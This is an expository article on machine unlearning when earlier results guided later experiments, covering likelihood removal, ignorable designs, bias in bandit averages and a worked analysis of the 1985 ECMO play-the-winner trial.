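# Deleting Data That Guided Later Experiments

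## Learning from experiments chosen one at a time

Machine unlearning removes the influence of some training data from a statistical model after training. The data usually come from a dataset collected beforehand, such as the medical records of a few thousand patients. Some systems instead run an experiment, update on the result and use the update to choose the next experiment, so an early result helps determine which later data exist. When someone deletes that early result, the results of the experiments it prompted remain. Working out what such a deletion removes requires some Bayesian statistics and experimental design theory as well as computer science.

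A *datum* is one experiment together with its result, written $(x, y)$, where $x$ is what somebody tried and $y$ is what they observed. The *record* is the ordered list of all experiments so far and their results, and $D_t$ is the record after $t$ experiments.

### Updating on data and undoing the update

Bayesian inference starts from a *prior* $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution over the possible values of some unknown quantity $\theta$. The *likelihood* $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ is the probability of getting result $y$ from experiment $x$ if $\theta$ were the true value. Multiply the prior by the likelihood of every datum, rescale so that the probabilities add up to one, and you have the *posterior*, the distribution over $\theta$ in the light of the data:

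$$p(\theta \mid D_t) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{t} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta).$$

Suppose a coin has an unknown probability of heads, $\theta$. A convenient prior is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. With $a = b = 1$ it is flat, so every value of $\theta$ starts out equally plausible. A head has likelihood $\theta$ and a tail has likelihood $1-\theta$, so each head adds one to $a$ and each tail adds one to $b$. If we start from the flat prior and toss heads, heads, tails, heads, the posterior is Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 4/6, or about 0.67.

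Now someone wants the first toss deleted. That toss contributed one factor of $\theta$ to the posterior, so dividing by $\theta$ removes it. The posterior was proportional to $\theta^3(1-\theta)$ and is now proportional to $\theta^2(1-\theta)$, which is Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 0.6. Computing the posterior from scratch on the three remaining tosses (heads, tails, heads) gives exactly the same distribution.

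Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, give the general rule. Split the data $D$ into an erased part $D_e$ and a remaining part $D_r$. Then

$$p(\theta \mid D_r) = \frac{p(\theta \mid D)\; p(D_e \mid D_r)}{p(D_e \mid \theta)}.$$

The factor $p(D_e \mid D_r)$ does not depend on $\theta$, so it only rescales the answer. For the coin it is 3/5, the probability of a head given the other three tosses. This gives $20\,\theta^3(1-\theta) \times \tfrac{3}{5} \div \theta = 12\,\theta^2(1-\theta)$, which is exactly the Beta(3, 2) density. The rule needs one assumption, that the erased and remaining data are independent given $\theta$. We use *likelihood removal* to mean dividing out the deleted datum's likelihood while keeping every other term.

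Unlike a coin with a Beta prior, a model often has no closed-form posterior, and the modeller has only an approximation, which is typically poor at values of $\theta$ where it puts little probability. Dividing by a small likelihood there magnifies the error. Nguyen and colleagues therefore skip the division wherever the approximate posterior falls below a chosen fraction of its peak. Fu, He and Tao (2022), in *Knowledge Removal in Sampling-Based Bayesian Inference*, treat posteriors represented only by random draws. Their method shifts every draw by the same estimated amount, and they acknowledge that a shift cannot reproduce the target exactly, because the target differs in shape from the original posterior. In both papers the target is the posterior on the remaining data, and the measure of failure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution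 is from another.

The coin example is also easy because nobody used the result of the first toss to decide whether to toss again or which coin to toss.

### Picking the next experiment

In statistics, *sequential experimental design* means choosing each trial after seeing the results of earlier ones. The related term in machine learning is *active learning*, where an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. Both use a *design rule*, a possibly randomized procedure that takes the record so far and returns the next experiment. Collecting data with such a rule is called *adaptive data collection*.

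One well-known design rule picks the experiment with the largest expected information gain. Write $H$ for entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. The expected information gain of experiment $x$ is the entropy of the current posterior minus the average entropy after seeing the result:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H\big[p(\theta \mid D_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x, D_t)}\, H\big[p(\theta \mid D_t, (x,y))\big].$$

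The average runs over the results that the current posterior predicts, since the real one is not in yet.

Suppose a compound starts to work at one of eight doses, all equally probable beforehand, and each test gives a clean yes or no. Testing dose 4 splits the possibilities evenly, a gain of one bit. Testing dose 1 will most likely give a no and rule out only one possibility, so its expected gain is about 0.54 bits. The rule therefore picks dose 4. The next test is at dose 2 if the compound works at dose 4, and at dose 6 if it doesn't. Because the first result determines the second dose, a record that lists dose 6 as the second test still shows that the compound failed at dose 4, even after someone deletes the first result.

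Real laboratories care about more than information. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the choice as a maximisation with four terms:

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \Big[\mathbb{E}\,U(y,x) + \eta\, \mathrm{EIG}(x) - \lambda\, \mathrm{Cost}(x) - \kappa\, \mathrm{Risk}(x)\Big].$$

Here $U$ is how useful the result would be in itself, for instance as a cheaper recipe, and the weights $\eta$, $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ set how much information, cost and risk count. Every term that involves a prediction depends on the record, so altering one early data point can change the maximum.

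Laboratories that automate such a loop are called self-driving laboratories. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists the steps of their cycle: represent the current state of knowledge, select the next experiment, turn it into a protocol, execute it with automated equipment, and analyse the data. The rule for selecting the next experiment can be a formula like the one above or something far less explicit. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed dyes to match a target light spectrum over six campaigns of 48 rounds each. The experimenters tried two such rules in the same loop, a standard optimisation algorithm and a large language model, and the language model reached the target in fewer rounds.

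A much larger loop, with OpenAI's language model GPT-5 as the designer, ran at the company Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins outside living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the work in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, and OpenAI announced it in February 2026 in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*. GPT-5 proposed a batch of mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the measurements went back to GPT-5 for the next batch. The six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 distinct mixtures on 480 plates. (The paper's overall total is 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates, and OpenAI's announcement gives those figures for the six rounds.) GPT-5 designed the first round of 7,502 mixtures without any experimental data. The second round, of 1,656, drew on the results of the first. By the end, a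 gram of protein cost \$422, compared with \$698 for the best earlier method.

Early results in that project could affect later experiments through the staff's choices as well as through the design rule. GPT-5's notes on the first round included criticism of the scatter between repeats of the same mixture, so the staff reformulated several stock solutions. The notes also contained so many suggestions for extra reagents that the team bought the commercially available ones and added them to the list for later rounds.

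### Why someone deletes a datum

The literature on unlearning discusses privacy more than any other reason for deleting data. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) opens with an email from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million people. The email told researchers to stop using the data of some participants who had withdrawn. European data protection law gives people a similar right against companies in certain circumstances. A person who withdraws for privacy wants others to be unable to learn their data, or at least to stop profiting from it. Even an accurate model fails this person if a stranger can work out their diagnosis from it.

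When data are deleted because of error or fraud, the purpose is to correct the conclusions rather than to keep the data secret. Smith and colleagues found design flaws in two of their 480 plates after the robots had run them; in one, the reactions exceeded the specified volume. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, list the correction of erroneous data among the uses of unlearning, and Nguyen and colleagues mention maliciously planted data. Publicly noting which result was wrong may do more good than silently deleting it. The experiments that followed from the faulty result may still be sound and worth keeping, even if nobody would have chosen them otherwise.

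Data can also be dangerous. OpenAI remarks that a model able to improve laboratory protocols may have implications for biosecurity, the prevention of harm from biological agents. Someone who deleted a hazardous protocol from a record would want the knowledge itself to be gone. Whether it is gone depends more on the rest of the record than on the deleted line, because a reader could learn as much from twenty later experiments that refined the protocol as from the original.

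### The retraining standard and differential privacy

Deleting a row from a database is simple, but it does not change the models already trained on it. *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) points this out and adds that the row's remaining influence on those models may be significant. A definition of deletion therefore has to specify what the model should look like afterwards.

The *retraining standard* requires that it look like a model trained afresh on the remaining data. Ginart and colleagues give the exact form. Let $A$ be a training algorithm, $D$ a dataset, and $D_{-i}$ the same dataset without its $i$-th datum. A deletion operation $R_A$ takes the dataset, the trained model and the index $i$, and returns a new model. It counts as deletion if, for every $D$ and $i$,

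$$R_A(D, A(D), i) =_d A(D_{-i}),$$

where $=_d$ means "has the same probability distribution as". The definition compares distributions because training usually involves chance, such as random starting values, and two runs on identical data can end in different models. Retraining from scratch meets the standard trivially. The research problem is to meet it for less, since training a large model can take weeks.

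An approximate form allows a small gap. Call two distributions *$(\varepsilon, \delta)$-indistinguishable* if, for every set $T$ of possible outcomes, each gives $T$ a probability of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the other's, plus $\delta$. For the model after deletion and the retrained model this means

$$\Pr[R_A(D, A(D), i) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_{-i}) \in T] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality with the two sides exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, an outcome that has probability 0.20 after retraining can have probability of at most about 0.22, plus $\delta$, after the cheaper deletion. Setting both numbers to zero brings back the exact form. Mercuri and colleagues state this condition for a model's predictions, which is weaker than asking it of the whole model with its internal parameters. They also found that definitions of unlearning vary substantially from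 paper to paper, and researchers dispute whether a match with retraining is the right goal in the first place.

*Differential privacy* uses the same inequality for a different comparison, one that involves no deletion. An algorithm $A$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one datum, $A(D)$ and $A(D')$ are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-indistinguishable. A person who sees the output can then tell very little about whether any particular datum was used. Designers usually achieve this by adding random noise.

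In general, neither support for deletion nor differential privacy implies the other. Ginart and colleagues point out that an operation that prints the entire dataset could support deletion by printing it again without the deleted line. This meets the retraining standard exactly but protects nobody's privacy. Conversely, a differentially private model is already close to the model that retraining would give, so its owner might answer a deletion request by leaving the model unchanged. Ginart and colleagues raise this option with reservations. The guarantee weakens as deletions accumulate (with $\delta = 0$, $k$ deletions increase $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$), and the designer has to decide at training time how many deletions the noise should cover.

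### Three meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers in these fields use "adaptive" for three different things, and a guarantee about one may not hold for the others. In adaptive data collection, earlier results determine the choice of later experiments. The dose-finding rule and the protein laboratory are both examples.

An *adaptive deletion request* depends on what the system has already published. Mercuri and colleagues observe that people may be more likely to ask for deletion once they know what a model has decided about them. Such requests can arise even when the dataset was collected all at once, without a design rule. This dependence matters because Ginart and colleagues, in the detailed version of their definition, require the choice of which datum to delete to be independent of the trained model. They give a separate, stricter "robust" definition for a requester who has seen the model.

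The later steps of a training algorithm can also depend on earlier ones while the dataset stays fixed. Ginart and colleagues give the example of k-means clustering, which sorts data points into $k$ groups by repeating two steps: assign each point to the nearest group centre, then move each centre to the average of its points. Each round's assignments depend on where the previous round left the centres. Their modified algorithm rounds the centres to a grid in each round and saves them. To delete a point, it goes back through the saved rounds and checks whether any centre would have landed on a different grid position without that point. If so, or if the point was one of the randomly chosen starting centres, the algorithm retrains from scratch. Otherwise, it keeps the old centres. On six datasets, this method and a second one in the paper together averaged a speed-up of more than a hundredfold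 over retraining.

That check is possible because the other data points would be the same if the deleted one had never been collected. For the protein laboratory, the same check would require knowing whether GPT-5 would have proposed the same 1,656 mixtures in the second round without some result from the first. If it would have proposed different mixtures, more computing could not complete the check, because nobody has measured them.

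## What removing a likelihood leaves behind

Removing the likelihood gave the right answer for the coin, where no toss guided a later one. To see what changes when a result did guide later experiments, we can write down the probability of the whole record, including the choices of which experiments to run, and then remove that result.

### The probability of a whole record

Each step of a sequential record has two parts: the design rule picks an experiment, and the experiment gives a result. Write $\pi_t(x_t \mid D_{t-1})$ for the probability that the rule picks $x_t$ when the record so far is $D_{t-1}$. A deterministic rule gives one experiment probability 1 and all others probability 0. The joint probability of $\theta$ and a record of $T$ experiments is then

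$$p(\theta, D_T) = p(\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \underbrace{\pi_t(x_t \mid D_{t-1})}_{\text{design factor}}\;\underbrace{p(y_t \mid x_t, \theta)}_{\text{likelihood}}.$$

The design factors depend on earlier results, often heavily, but none of them contains $\theta$. For a given record, their product is therefore the same for every value of $\theta$, and it cancels when the posterior is normalized. This leaves the ordinary posterior, which is proportional to the prior times the likelihoods.

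This cancellation is very convenient in practice, because nobody can write down the probability that GPT-5 would propose one particular batch of 1,656 protein mixtures, and an analyst with the complete record doesn't need it. But the cancellation requires that the rule use no information about $\theta$ beyond the record and the analyst's prior. A chemist who has seen unpublished results may choose well for reasons that aren't in the record, and then the choice itself is evidence about $\theta$. The same is true of a language model trained on papers the analyst hasn't read.

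Statisticians call a design *ignorable* when its choices can drop out of the calculation like this. The idea comes from work on missing data, where Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) gave two conditions under which a Bayesian analyst may ignore whatever caused the gaps. First, the data must be *missing at random*, meaning that the probability of this pattern of gaps, given the observed values, does not depend on the missing ones. Second, any unknown parameter of the process that caused the gaps must be distinct from $\theta$, so that learning one gives no information about the other. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) points out that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so ignoring a process that violates them can still be harmless in a particular case.

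*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) describes a hypothetical table that lets us treat a sequential record as a missing-data problem. Before any work starts, the table holds the result that every possible experiment would give, with every cell covered. Running an experiment uncovers one cell, and most cells are never uncovered. The design rule picks the next cell using only the cells already uncovered, so the data are missing at random. Deleting an early result covers its cell again. Because the rule used that result to pick later cells, the pattern of covered cells now depends on a covered value, and the data are no longer missing at random.

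Even with a complete record, "ignorable" refers only to the posterior formula and doesn't imply protection against a bad prior. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1984), in *Sensitivity of Bayes Inference with Data-Dependent Stopping Rules*, studied experimenters who look at the results to decide when to stop. Stopping this way leaves the posterior formula the same as for a fixed number of trials, but it makes a wrong prior more harmful in repeated use. Their example uses 95% intervals computed from an incorrect flat prior.

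### The design factors after a deletion

Suppose someone deletes the result $y_i$, and suppose for simplicity that everybody still knows which experiment $x_i$ it came from. A reader who knows the design rule has to allow for every value that $y_i$ might have had:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{rest}) \propto \underbrace{p(\theta)\prod_{t \neq i} p(y_t \mid x_t, \theta)}_{\text{likelihood removal}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\sum_{y_i} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\prod_{t>i} \pi_t(x_t \mid D_{t-1})}_{\text{what the later choices add}}.$$

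Inside the sum, each $D_{t-1}$ contains the trial value of $y_i$. The sum is a weighted average of the probability that the rule would have made the later choices, with weights that depend on $\theta$. If that probability does not depend on $y_i$, it moves outside the sum, the weights add up to one, and likelihood removal is exactly right. Otherwise the sum generally varies with $\theta$, and the later choices are evidence about $\theta$.

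Survey statisticians met this problem long before anyone worried about unlearning. Sugden and Smith (1984), in *Ignorable and Informative Designs in Survey Sampling Inference*, distinguish the sampler, who draws the sample, from the analyst, who receives the data later. The sampler works from *design variables* such as the size of each unit in the population. The analyst may never see them. A design that the sampler can safely ignore may be *informative* for the analyst, in which case the analyst has to model the selection explicitly. Their main condition for avoiding this is

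$$p(s \mid z) = p(s \mid d),$$

where $s$ is the chosen sample, $z$ is the full set of design variables, and $d$ is whatever design information the analyst has.

One of their examples is a study that takes the first $n$ patients to arrive in a doctor's waiting room. The condition holds if the data give the order of arrival. It fails if they give only the clock times at which the sampled patients arrived, because whether those patients came first depends on when everybody else came. Simple random sampling meets the condition regardless of what the analyst knows, since it uses no design variable. When a result is deleted from a sequential record, it plays the same role as a design variable withheld from the analyst.

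Sugden and Smith also compare two likelihoods for the analyst's data. The full likelihood averages over the possible values of the withheld variables and includes the probability of selection. The *face-value likelihood*, a term they take from Dawid and Dickey, uses the same average but leaves selection out. In the formula above, leaving selection out sets every design factor to one, so the sum also equals one and the result is likelihood removal. An analyst who only divides out the deleted likelihood is therefore using the face-value likelihood for the surviving experiments.

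### An example with three experiments

Let $\theta$ be 0 or 1 with equal odds. Experiment A reports the value of $\theta$ and is correct 80% of the time. The laboratory runs experiment B if A reports 1 and experiment C if A reports 0. With no report, it picks B or C with equal probability. B succeeds with probability 0.7 if $\theta = 1$ and 0.4 if $\theta = 0$. C succeeds with probability 0.6 if $\theta = 1$ and 0.5 if $\theta = 0$.

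A reports 1, so the laboratory runs B, and B succeeds. The odds of $\theta = 1$ against $\theta = 0$ start at 1. A's report multiplies them by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and B's success multiplies them by $0.7/0.4 = 1.75$. The odds are now 7 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.875 that $\theta = 1$.

Someone then deletes A's report. Likelihood removal divides the odds by 4, leaving 1.75 to 1, or a probability of 0.636. This meets the retraining standard exactly, because recalculating from the one remaining datum, B's success, gives the same probability.

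A reader who never saw A's report may know only the design rule, that the laboratory ran B, and that B succeeded. The laboratory runs B only after a report of 1, which has probability 0.8 if $\theta = 1$ and 0.2 if $\theta = 0$. The choice of B therefore multiplies the odds by 4, exactly as the deleted report did, so the reader still reaches 0.875 despite the deletion.

A randomised rule leaks less. Suppose the laboratory picks B with probability 0.75 after a report of 1 and with probability 0.25 after a report of 0. Then

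$$P(\text{B} \mid \theta = 1) = 0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.65,$$
$$P(\text{B} \mid \theta = 0) = 0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.35.$$

The choice of B now multiplies the odds by about 1.86, which raises the reader's probability from 0.636 to 0.765. That still restores a little over half of the difference between 0.636 and 0.875. The full posterior and the result of likelihood removal do not change, because neither calculation uses the rule.

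Randomising helps less if the same result guides several choices. If the laboratory applies this rule three times, each time using only A's report, and picks B every time, the three choices together multiply the odds by about 3.5, compared with 4 for the report itself.

### Three posteriors that are easy to confuse

Likelihood removal gives the posterior that the surviving results support at face value, here 0.636. A reader who knows the design rule has a posterior of 0.875, or 0.765 under the randomised version of the rule. A person who asks for a deletion may instead want the posterior the laboratory would have reached from the *counterfactual record*, which is the record that would have arisen if the deleted datum, here A's report, had played no part in any choice.

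In the example, the laboratory without a report picks B or C with equal probability. If it picks B and gets the same result as the actual experiment, the posterior is 0.636. If it picks C, the posterior is 0.545 after a success and 0.444 after a failure. Nobody knows which result C would have given, because nobody ran it. The counterfactual record may therefore depend on an entry in the table of all possible results that no one has observed.

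The laboratory could try to predict C's result, but any prediction starts from a probability for $\theta$, and the deletion has put that probability in dispute. Starting from 0.875, which uses the deleted report, C succeeds with probability 0.588. Starting from 0.636, which ignores what the choice of B implies about the report, C succeeds with probability 0.564. Either starting point would give a distribution over possible records, and the gap between the two predictions widens with every step because C's missing result would have helped to choose the next experiment.

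The posterior left after removing a likelihood is easy to mistake for the counterfactual posterior because the two are the same in the case where the laboratory would have run B anyway and B would have succeeded again.

The problem is milder when the candidates for study exist in advance. In *selective sampling*, an algorithm goes through a fixed set of data points and requests a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", only where it is uncertain. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) examines what happens when someone deletes one of the labelled points. On a rerun without that point, the algorithm might request labels it had skipped and, if its decisions depend on earlier labels, skip some it had requested. The remaining labelled points may therefore not be the ones a rerun would have selected.

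Lu and colleagues choose not to reconstruct that other selection. Finding it would take a lot of computing, and they argue that privacy doesn't require it, since an attacker could not know about a point that the system never used or stored. This is a reasonable argument about privacy, but it doesn't show that the remaining sample is the one an unguided search would have produced. The unlabelled points are still available to look up, whereas a laboratory would have to run new experiments to get its counterfactual record.

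### How wrong the face-value answer can be

Suppose 10,000 laboratories run the example with the deterministic rule, and $\theta = 1$ in half of them. A's result is 1 at 5,000 of the laboratories, and these go on to run B. Of these, 4,000 (80%) have $\theta = 1$ before anyone looks at B's result. Likelihood removal instead starts all of them from a probability of 50%.

If every laboratory then deletes A's report, the four possible remainders look like this:

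| What remains | Laboratories | Of these, $\theta = 1$ | Actual share | Likelihood removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| B succeeded | 3,200 | 2,800 | 87.5% | 63.6% |
| B failed | 1,800 | 1,200 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| C succeeded | 2,600 | 600 | 23.1% | 54.5% |
| C failed | 2,400 | 400 | 16.7% | 44.4% |

The posterior of a reader who knows the rule matches the actual share in every row. Likelihood removal gives the wrong posterior in every row, and in the two middle rows that posterior is on the wrong side of 50%. When B fails, likelihood removal favours $\theta = 0$, which is false in two laboratories out of three. The failure is evidence against $\theta = 1$, but it is weaker than the evidence for $\theta = 1$ from the decision to run B.

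Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, analyse a family of puzzles with the same structure, including the Monty Hall problem, the best known. A contestant picks door 1 of three, with a car behind one door and goats behind the others. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. A contestant who takes this to mean only "the car is not behind door 3" gives doors 1 and 2 equal chances. But the host had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, whereas he could have opened door 2 or door 3 if it was behind door 1. Over many games, contestants who switch win two times out of three.

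Someone can take an observation at face value only if it is equally probable in every state of the world compatible with it, a condition called *coarsening at random*. In the A/B/C example, the laboratory runs B with probability 0.8 in one state and 0.2 in the other, so the condition fails. Grünwald and Halpern show that it holds rather rarely, and that in some set-ups it cannot hold. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example of such a set-up, in which someone throws a die and tells you either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, choosing at random when both are true. When you are told {1, 2, 3, 4}, the result is in the long run a 3 in only 1/6 of cases and a 1 in 1/3 of them, so it would be wrong to give each number a probability of 1/4. If the person always said {1, 2, 3, 4} when both were true, 1/4 would be correct after that statement, but {3,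 4, 5, 6} would then mean that the result was a 5 or a 6. No way of choosing makes 1/4 correct after both statements, because the person would have to say {1, 2, 3, 4} every time the result was a 3 or a 4, and also say {3, 4, 5, 6} every time.

### When likelihood removal is the right answer

A good objection to calling likelihood removal a mistake is that it gives the laboratory the same answer someone else could reach by sound reasoning. Suppose a colleague in another building ran B because the materials happened to be on the shelf, and saw it succeed. She starts from even odds, multiplies by 1.75 and believes $\theta = 1$ with probability 0.636. If 10,000 people ran B for reasons like hers, B would succeed for 5,500 of them, and $\theta$ would be 1 for 3,500 of those, which is 63.6%.

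It is a mistake only if the laboratory's situation differs from hers in a way that bears on $\theta$. Her reason for running B was equally probable under both values of $\theta$, and the defence holds whenever the laboratory's reason was too. It holds, for instance, if the rule would have picked B whatever A's result. (A later section covers rules that use no results at all.) It also holds if the rule did use A's result but that result was unrelated to $\theta$, as when A measured the price of a reagent and the laboratory then ran the cheaper experiment.

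That second case depends on what one wants to know. The choice of the cheaper experiment may carry no information about $\theta$ but a good deal about the price. Sugden and Smith work out an example in which a survey takes a single unit from a population and measures its size and a response that tends to increase with size. They compare picking the unit at random, picking the largest, and picking with probability proportional to size. All three schemes lead to the same posterior for how the response depends on size, but to different posteriors for the total over the whole population. Deleting a result can therefore be harmless for one conclusion in a paper and distort another.

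The correct probability also depends on why the laboratory deleted A's report. If the instrument was broken and printed 0 or 1 at random, the choice of B carries no information about $\theta$, and 0.636 is correct even for a reader who knows the rule. If a participant withdrew for privacy, the report's accuracy is unchanged, and that reader should stay at 0.875. If the laboratory deletes only reports it has found to be false, the reader can infer that A wrongly reported 1, so $\theta$ is certainly 0. The surviving record is identical in all three cases, so likelihood removal always returns 0.636, which is correct only in the first case.

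Grünwald and Halpern concede that people often cannot say what the relevant probabilities of a protocol are, or even what alternatives it contained. A stranger who doesn't know the rule, has no idea why the laboratory ran B, and sees no reason to think the choice more likely under one value of $\theta$ can coherently settle on 0.636. The laboratory can't, because it wrote the rule. A stranger who suspects that laboratories tend to run B after encouraging signs can't either, and should settle somewhere above 0.636, without being able to say exactly where.

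While the record is complete, analysts can compute the posterior without knowing how the designer chose each experiment. After a result is deleted, a correct posterior requires the probability of each later choice under every value the deleted result might have had. If the designer used a formula such as expected information gain, a computer can calculate these probabilities. If the designer was a language model reading laboratory notes, analysts would have to run the same version many times on altered notes, with the same settings, and might still be unable to estimate some very small probabilities.

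Likelihood removal is still a legitimate way to summarize the evidence from B's result alone in such a case. A laboratory can publish the factor of 1.75 and let readers combine it with whatever odds they consider right for an experiment chosen that way. The laboratory goes wrong if it applies the factor to even odds and presents the resulting 0.636 as its own belief about $\theta$.

### Averages from adaptively collected data

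Most people summarise experiments with averages rather than posteriors, and adaptive data collection distorts averages even when nobody deletes anything. The standard setting for studying this is the *multi-armed bandit*, a fixed set of options, called arms, each with an unknown mean payoff. In each round the experimenter draws from one arm and uses the results so far to choose the next arm.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that every arm's observed average is, in expectation, at or below its true mean if the selection rule meets two conditions. First, raising an arm's average while everything else stays the same never makes the rule less likely to pick that arm. Second, when the rule does not pick an arm, that arm's results do not affect which other arm it picks. Several common bandit algorithms meet both conditions.

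The bias arises because luck affects how soon the experimenter comes back. An arm that starts with lucky draws gets more draws, which pull its average down towards the truth. An arm that starts with unlucky draws gets fewer, so its average stays too low. Nie and colleagues give a case small enough to check by hand. Two arms pay 1 or 0, with success probabilities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The experimenter draws once from each and then draws a third time from whichever did better, taking arm 1 if they tie. The bias in arm 1's average is

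$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2.$$

When both probabilities are 0.5, the expected value of arm 1's average is 0.4375. All the shortfall comes from runs in which arm 1 returns 0 and arm 2 returns 1, because arm 1 then gets no second draw.

Deleting the first draw from arm 2, the one that arm 1 had to match, doesn't change arm 1's results, so arm 1's average is still 0.4375. The bias remains even though a result that helped cause it is gone, and it can't be detected from arm 1's remaining numbers.

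Shin and colleagues found an exact expression for the bias that holds for any sampling rule. If $\hat\mu$ is the average for an arm and $N$ is the number of draws from it, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu] - \mu = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

In the two-arm example the covariance is about 0.109 and the expected number of draws is 1.75, which gives the same shortfall of 0.0625. The formula also shows that the bias can be upward. If the experimenter alternates between the arms and stops at the first success from arm 1, high averages go with few draws, so the covariance is negative. For $\mu_1 = 0.5$, the expected average is then about 0.69. Selecting the arm with the highest average at the end also biases that average upward. Shin and colleagues call the paper by Nie and colleagues "misleading for practitioners" because its theorem covers only an arm and a stopping time fixed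 in advance. A reader might trust a high average as a conservative estimate when it is too high.

The direction of the bias can also depend on which outcomes one considers. In *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020) consider a company that tests several prototypes of an online service and declares one promising as soon as its average revenue crosses a threshold. The averages are too high over all possible outcomes, but too low among the prototypes that never cross the threshold. If the company then deleted its records of those prototypes, the remaining averages would overstate revenue by more than the full set did.

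Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, work out how large these biases are in long experiments that use UCB1. This widely used algorithm adds a bonus to the average of each arm it has rarely tried, then picks the arm with the highest total. Measured in standard errors, the bias shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, though an arm that is strictly better than all the others has a much smaller bias. For two equally good arms whose payoffs have a standard deviation of one, their formula gives a bias of roughly 0.095 standard errors after a million rounds and about 0.067 after a trillion.

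A bias of a tenth of a standard error is small, and its main effect cancels in two-sided tests. But a one-sided test of whether an arm's mean reward is lower than claimed produces too many false positives. Algorithms that explore more have less bias, but they collect less reward because they spend more rounds on inferior arms.

None of this contradicts the claim that an adaptive design is ignorable when the record is complete. Bias is an average over all the records that could have arisen for a fixed value of the unknown, while a posterior is conditioned on the record that did arise. Rubin therefore adds a requirement for inference from sampling distributions. The data must also be *observed at random*, which roughly means that the pattern of missing data doesn't depend on the observed values either. An adaptive rule violates this by definition. *On the definition of an informative vs. an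 ignorable nuisance process* (Bonnéry and Sedransk, 2019) builds the distinction into its definitions, which vary with the type of inference and its purpose.

Deletion does make the bias harder to correct. A common correction, inverse propensity weighting, divides each result by the probability with which the rule chose that experiment, so that results from unlikely choices count for more. Wang and colleagues point out that this method requires every arm to have had some chance of selection at every step, which rules out deterministic algorithms such as UCB1. For randomised rules, the analyst needs the record as it stood at each choice, including any results since deleted, to compute the probabilities. A laboratory could instead store the probabilities as it goes, but these can reveal deleted results. In the randomised version of the A/B/C example, it would have stored 0.75 next to experiment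 B, and the rule assigns B that probability only after a report of 1.

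## Reading a deleted result from later choices

Even without stored probabilities, later choices often reveal a deleted result. Two published studies contain enough detail to measure how much the choices reveal. The first is a medical trial from 1985 in which each infant's outcome changed the odds of treatment for the next one. The second, from 2026, uses private images to decide which public images a model trains on. No one in either study deleted a result and kept the choices it had guided, so the effects of deletion have to be worked out from the published rules and records.

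### The urn in the ECMO trial

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) uses a simplified heart-lung machine to draw blood from a vein, add oxygen and return it to the body while the lungs rest. In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) tested it on newborns who they estimated had at least an 80% risk of dying under conventional care. They were reluctant to withhold a possibly lifesaving treatment from half the infants, so they used a "randomized play-the-winner" rule, which raises the odds of assigning the next patient to whichever treatment is doing better.

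The rule works like drawing from an urn that starts with one ECMO ball and one conventional ball. For each infant, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and gives the infant the matching treatment. They then add a ball of the same type if the infant survives, or of the other type if the infant dies. Statisticians put the assignments in sealed envelopes and prepared spares in case an infant qualified before the previous outcome was known. This never happened, so every draw reflected all earlier outcomes.

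The first infant drew ECMO and survived. The second drew conventional care and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The next eight infants all drew ECMO and survived. Randomisation then stopped, and the doctors gave ECMO to two more infants, who also survived. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) gives the same sequence.

Suppose the second infant's family had the outcome deleted, while the infant's treatment and everyone else's data stayed in the record. If the infant died, the chance of the eight ECMO draws that followed was

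$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times\tfrac{4}{5}\times\cdots\times\tfrac{10}{11} = \tfrac{3}{11}.$$

If the infant survived, the urn held two balls of each type, and the chance was

$$\tfrac{2}{4}\times\tfrac{3}{5}\times\cdots\times\tfrac{9}{11} = \tfrac{3}{55}.$$

The table also includes the case in which the outcome was never used to update the urn. All three calculations take the survival of the infants on ECMO as given.

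| Second infant's outcome | ECMO and conventional balls at the third draw | Chance of eight ECMO draws in a row |
|---|---:|---:|
| Died | 3 and 1 | 3/11 (27%) |
| Survived | 2 and 2 | 3/55 (5.5%) |
| Never entered the urn | 2 and 1 | 1/5 (20%) |

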